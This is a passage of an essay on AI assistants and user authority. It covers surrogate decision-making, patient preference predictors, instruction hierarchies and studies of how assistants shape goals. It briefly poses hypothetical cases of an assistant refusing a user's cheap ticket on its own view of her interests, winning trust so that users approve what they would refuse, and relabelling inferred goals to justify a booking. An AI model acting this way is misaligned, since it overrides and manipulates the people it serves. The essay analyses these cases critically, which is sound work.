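The proposal is weaker on conflicts between parts of the role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests. An assistant that believed the traveller valued her health could cite that principle to refuse her the cheap ticket, but would then be acting on its own view of her interests. A role therefore needs a rule about who makes the final decision. Somebody also has to write the role, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate and agree on it. However, they acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive, and an agreed role could include some of those.

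### From what people do to what an assistant should do

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) adds that even a complete description of what people do and prefer would not establish what an assistant ought to do. The argument comes from the philosopher David Hume, who observed that no set of facts implies what ought to happen without a premise about what ought to happen. A person who picks answer A over answer B may be acting on a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding. The recorded choice is the same in each case and doesn't show whether the assistant should act on it.

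A designer could reply that she can simply assume the premise that the assistant ought to serve the user's reward function, and use the data only to estimate that function, as in an assistance game. Spizzirri answers that this assumption still needs to be justified, and that it may be false. If some values have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, there may be no true reward function to estimate. An assistance game represents uncertainty about which reward function a person has, but not about whether the person has one.

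The logical point is sound, but it applies to every method of choosing actions. Spizzirri's recommendation of systems whose values keep developing through contact with people also rests on a premise that no data can prove. Designers can still adopt a premise openly, defend it and replace it if it works badly. "Tell the traveller about anything that would probably change her mind" is a reasonable premise for a travel assistant, although nobody could derive it from her bookings.

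Spizzirri mainly criticizes specifications that have stopped changing in response to their effects. He accepts fixed specifications for limited tools that people monitor, which would include most systems for booking flights. Fixed specifications become more dangerous as a system becomes more autonomous and changes the world around it. In Spizzirri's example, designers teach an assistant to get consent, defined as explicit approval, before important actions. Over time the assistant wins its users' trust, because trusting users are easier to help, and they begin to approve things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant still follows its rule, but users' approval no longer protects them as the designers intended.

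This is a serious problem for any arrangement in which the person decides both the goal and the action, because she can have the formal right to decide and still have little real control. But the example is hypothetical, and Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can build the alternative.

### Patients who cannot speak

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) open *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* with a patient who, unlike the people in this section's earlier examples, can't answer questions. S, a married woman of 26, has a cardiac arrest and a severe brain injury. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue treatment.

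In many countries, someone close to the patient decides as a *surrogate*, under a standard called *substituted judgment*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided in these circumstances and a moral claim that the right choice is the one the patient would have made. A more accurate prediction helps answer the factual question but doesn't support the moral claim.

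Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report the results of their 2006 review of 16 studies, in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates answered questions about hypothetical illnesses. The surrogates predicted the patients' treatment choices correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. Several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

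Newer figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews studies involving dementia and other cognitive impairment and gives a median agreement of 71%, with half of the results between 64% and 75% and a full range of 33% to 100%. One study in that review linked earlier discussions to better predictions, so the evidence on them is less uniform than the 2006 review suggests. *I Wish I Knew* describes research in which discussions appeared only to make surrogates less likely to say they didn't know.

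Even these percentages can overstate how accurate surrogates are. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study of 200 patient-surrogate pairs that used hypothetical strokes. In one scenario, patients could have a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment.

| | Patient wanted the drug | Patient did not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicted yes | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicted no | 4 | 1 |

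The surrogates were right in 192 cases, or 96%. But someone who predicted "yes" for everyone would have been right in 195. Researchers allow for this with *Cohen's kappa*,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Patients and surrogates each said yes 97.5% of the time, so chance would produce agreement of 0.975² + 0.025² = 95.1%. The observed agreement was 96%, which gives a kappa of (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Individual predictions matter most for the five patients who didn't want the drug, and the surrogates correctly identified only one of them.

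Surrogates don't always try to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study, mainly of white, educated American women, in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates wanted to respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own.

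When a patient has stated her goals, the care orders that other people write for her may still not match them. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* reports a study at several hospitals in which documented care orders agreed with patients' expressed preferences in only 30.2% of cases.

### A correct prediction is not consent

Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether a computer could predict a patient's treatment preferences as well as a surrogate could. They first tried a single rule based on surveys of the American public. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and it used no information about the individual patient. In the scenarios they could compare, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%, though these scenarios were probably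 easier than average.

Critics objected to such predictors even if they were accurate. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the worry that a decision based on correlations with race, age or social position doesn't reflect the patient's own values. Earp and colleagues responded with a *personalised patient preference predictor*, a language model that would be trained further on one person's material, which could include her emails, her medical records, and her answers to questions about treatment while she was well. For S, it might predict that she would want to continue artificial nutrition even if most women like her would not.

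The predictor was hypothetical when Earp and colleagues proposed it. The closest evidence came from models that imitated particular authors' writing and arguments, but a model that can write like someone may still be unable to predict that person's medical decisions. Earp and colleagues argue that the predictor would only have to be more accurate than surrogates, whose accuracy they describe as near chance. The 68% average suggests that surrogates do better than that, though the low kappas in the stroke study give the description some support.

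Even if the predictor were right 95% of the time, it would only provide evidence of what S would say, just as Emily's past deletions were only evidence of what she wanted. Consent is something a person does, and she can also refuse it, attach conditions or ask for more time.

Earp and colleagues address part of this objection. Patients may care about how others reach a decision as well as about the treatment, so the predictor would also estimate whom S would want to involve and how strongly she felt about it. This could be very useful to a divided family. But predicting that she would want her husband to decide is not the same as her appointing him, just as predicting that she would refuse treatment is not the same as her refusing it.

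The objection has limits too. S can't consent to anything, so doctors who ignore the predictor and continue the treatment also act without her consent. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* adds that these decisions often have no medically best answer, because they depend on how the patient would weigh the risks and outcomes. A good prediction of that is then among the most relevant evidence available. The objection is stronger against letting the predictor decide than against letting a person with legal authority use its result, because that person can question the result and answer for the choice.

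People could also give real permission in advance. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that patients state, while they are well, whether they would want a surrogate or a predictor to decide for them. S would then have used her own authority to choose the method, even though she didn't make the decision itself.

Surrogates have mixed views on preference predictors. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor. The other five would not use one because they based decisions on the patient's best interests. A major theme was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. Some also feared that predictors might be used to deny expensive care. If a hospital wanted to save money, someone independent would need to check how it used even an accurate predictor.

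S's family need a prediction because she can't answer, but the traveller can answer a text message, so the medical case gives little support to an ordinary assistant that acts on predictions alone.

### Supporting a decision instead of making it

Many people who are not in S's condition also have trouble making or expressing decisions. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to give them access to the support they may need to use it. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that states should replace substituted decision-making with *supported decision-making*, in which the person decides with help. If serious efforts fail to establish what the person wants, the committee calls for the best interpretation of their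 will and preferences rather than a judgment of their best interests. Some governments do not accept that substituted decision-making must end altogether.

Suppose a man has lost most of his speech after a stroke and has to choose where to live. A substitute decision-maker could consult a model of his preferences and sign the papers for whichever home it ranked highest. A supporter could use the same model to find three homes he might like, show him photographs, take him to visit them and watch what he points to or pushes away. The supporter leaves the decision to him, and looks for other homes if he rejects all three.

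Someone who means to support a person's decision can also end up making it for them. Whoever selects the three homes has already ruled out the rest, and a tired man may point to the first photograph. A careful supporter would include an option that the model ranked low and ask again another day. S can't communicate at all, so no one can help her make the decision herself, and someone still has to interpret what she would have wanted.

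### Who ranks the instructions

A commercial assistant usually answers to the company that trained the model, a business that builds a product on it, and the user. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are the two companies' published rules for their models. In versions published by early 2026, both generally placed the company's own rules above the business's instructions, and those instructions above the user's. OpenAI calls the business a "developer" and Anthropic calls it an "operator". Both documents also gave users some protections that the business couldn't remove.

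Suppose an airline runs the traveller's assistant and tells it to offer only the airline's own flights. Under this kind of ranking, the assistant can follow that instruction, which limits its actions. But if the airline told it to say falsely that the $340 flight was sold out, the airline would be using the assistant to deceive the person it was supposed to help. A rule against deceiving users this way lets the traveller make her own decision, though she may have to look elsewhere for a cheaper flight.

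Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes a *mandate* from ownership. A mandate is a principal's permission for the assistant to act on her behalf, and she can revoke it. The owner keeps the system running and can shut it down. If the traveller revokes her mandate, the assistant may no longer book anything for her, although the airline that owns it can keep it running for other customers. The airline can also shut it down without her agreement. Neither power gives the airline the right to decide where she should go. The framework is theoretical, and Dias Ferreira reports no experiments with it.

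Outside limits are necessary because the user and the assistant can agree on something that harms other people. A traveller shouldn't be able to have her assistant cancel a stranger's seat, even if she has a good reason to fly. Companies can also write and test rules that would be too much work for each user to develop. But they have commercial interests, and most users had no part in writing the rules. The ranking settles which instruction takes priority in a conflict, but not whether the people who wrote it were entitled to decide, and users have to rely on courts, regulators and competitors to challenge them.

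### Who shapes goals in practice

Rules that give the user authority over the goal may not describe what happens in a long conversation. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, analysed 638 logs of people working with language models on programming, data analysis, writing and planning. They treated a goal as an outcome plus a list of checkable requirements, such as a full-day Manhattan itinerary that must include a rest stop after lunch. They used other language models to trace who had introduced each requirement and what had influenced it.

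The models accounted for 11–26% of the goal shaping and 96–99% of the execution. People mostly set the direction, but the models contributed more to the details. In chat conversations, the models introduced 33% of the requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. They also influenced people's own requirements. For example, a user might realise she wanted a shorter draft only after seeing one.

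In simulations, the assistant introduced 31% of the requirements with an ordinary simulated user and 70% when that user could choose to be vague. A traveller who doesn't say where she wants to sleep gives her assistant a similar opportunity to introduce a requirement.

The assistant's share also rose from 24.5% to 42.9% when it had to send a message before using a tool. Silent agents don't necessarily leave more decisions to people, though. An assistant that announces "I'll look for flights with one stop" has added a requirement that the user can reject, but one that searches for such flights without saying so may have made the same decision. Counting requirements can therefore miss some of the influence that users would most want to know about.

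Kim and colleagues also showed ten people an analysis of their own travel-planning conversations. On a five-point scale, participants then rated their contribution to carrying out the work 1.8 points lower on average, but rated their contribution to shaping the goal 0.2 points higher. The results therefore don't show that people had overestimated their control of the goal. Nine of the ten noticed something new about the collaboration. One agreed with the final result but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

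The study has few participants, all frequent users of AI, and its scores depend on language models' judgments, though manual checks found these over 90% accurate. It provides stronger evidence that assistants help shape users' goals than that this is harmful. In the simulations, the number of requirements was almost uncorrelated with the quality of the result, and many users may be glad to leave details to the assistant. The traveller might be happy for the assistant to add a rest stop to her itinerary, but much less happy if it decided that she doesn't mind sleeping in airports.

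### Who may edit a record of goals

Writing goals down is one way to make such influence visible. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people and AI systems share a lasting record of goals at work. Each entry would describe what someone wants to achieve, why it matters, how they plan to do it, who is responsible, who else is involved, and when and where the work happens. It would also show whether a person stated the goal or a system proposed it, and how the goal had changed. Goals a system had inferred would not automatically have the same status as goals their owner had endorsed.

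Molinaro and colleagues want systems to suggest goals and people to revise and endorse them. They cite a study in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on goals written by AI, even when the AI's goals were equally relevant and better formulated. Molinaro and colleagues largely leave open who should be allowed to change the record, which matters because anyone who can edit the record can direct an assistant that acts on it.

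The traveller's record might contain these entries.

| Entry | Who added it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Be in San Francisco by noon on Friday | Traveller | Stated |
| Spend as little as possible | Traveller | Stated |
| Doesn't mind overnight stops | Assistant, from one earlier trip | Inferred |
| Use the company's partner airline | Employer | Company rule |

Only the traveller should be able to change an entry's label from "inferred" to "stated", and she should also be able to delete the entry. If the assistant could change the label, it could use that to justify booking the night in Dallas. Her employer can reasonably add rules for trips it pays for, but it should add them under its own name, where she can see them. If the employer could rewrite her entries, the assistant would pursue the employer's goals while she believed it was pursuing hers.

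The user won't want to approve every small revision, as Molinaro and colleagues recognise. The assistant could treat its guesses as provisional and ask her to confirm one only before it affects something important. For instance, it could use a guess about overnight stops to sort flights, but would have to check with her before buying a ticket.

Permission to read the record needs limits too. Molinaro and colleagues warn that employers could use the record to monitor their workers and define what they should pursue. Suppose the traveller is paying for this trip herself to interview for a job with her employer's competitor. The assistant may need to know about the interview to understand why she can't be late, but her employer has no right to read that entry, let alone change it.
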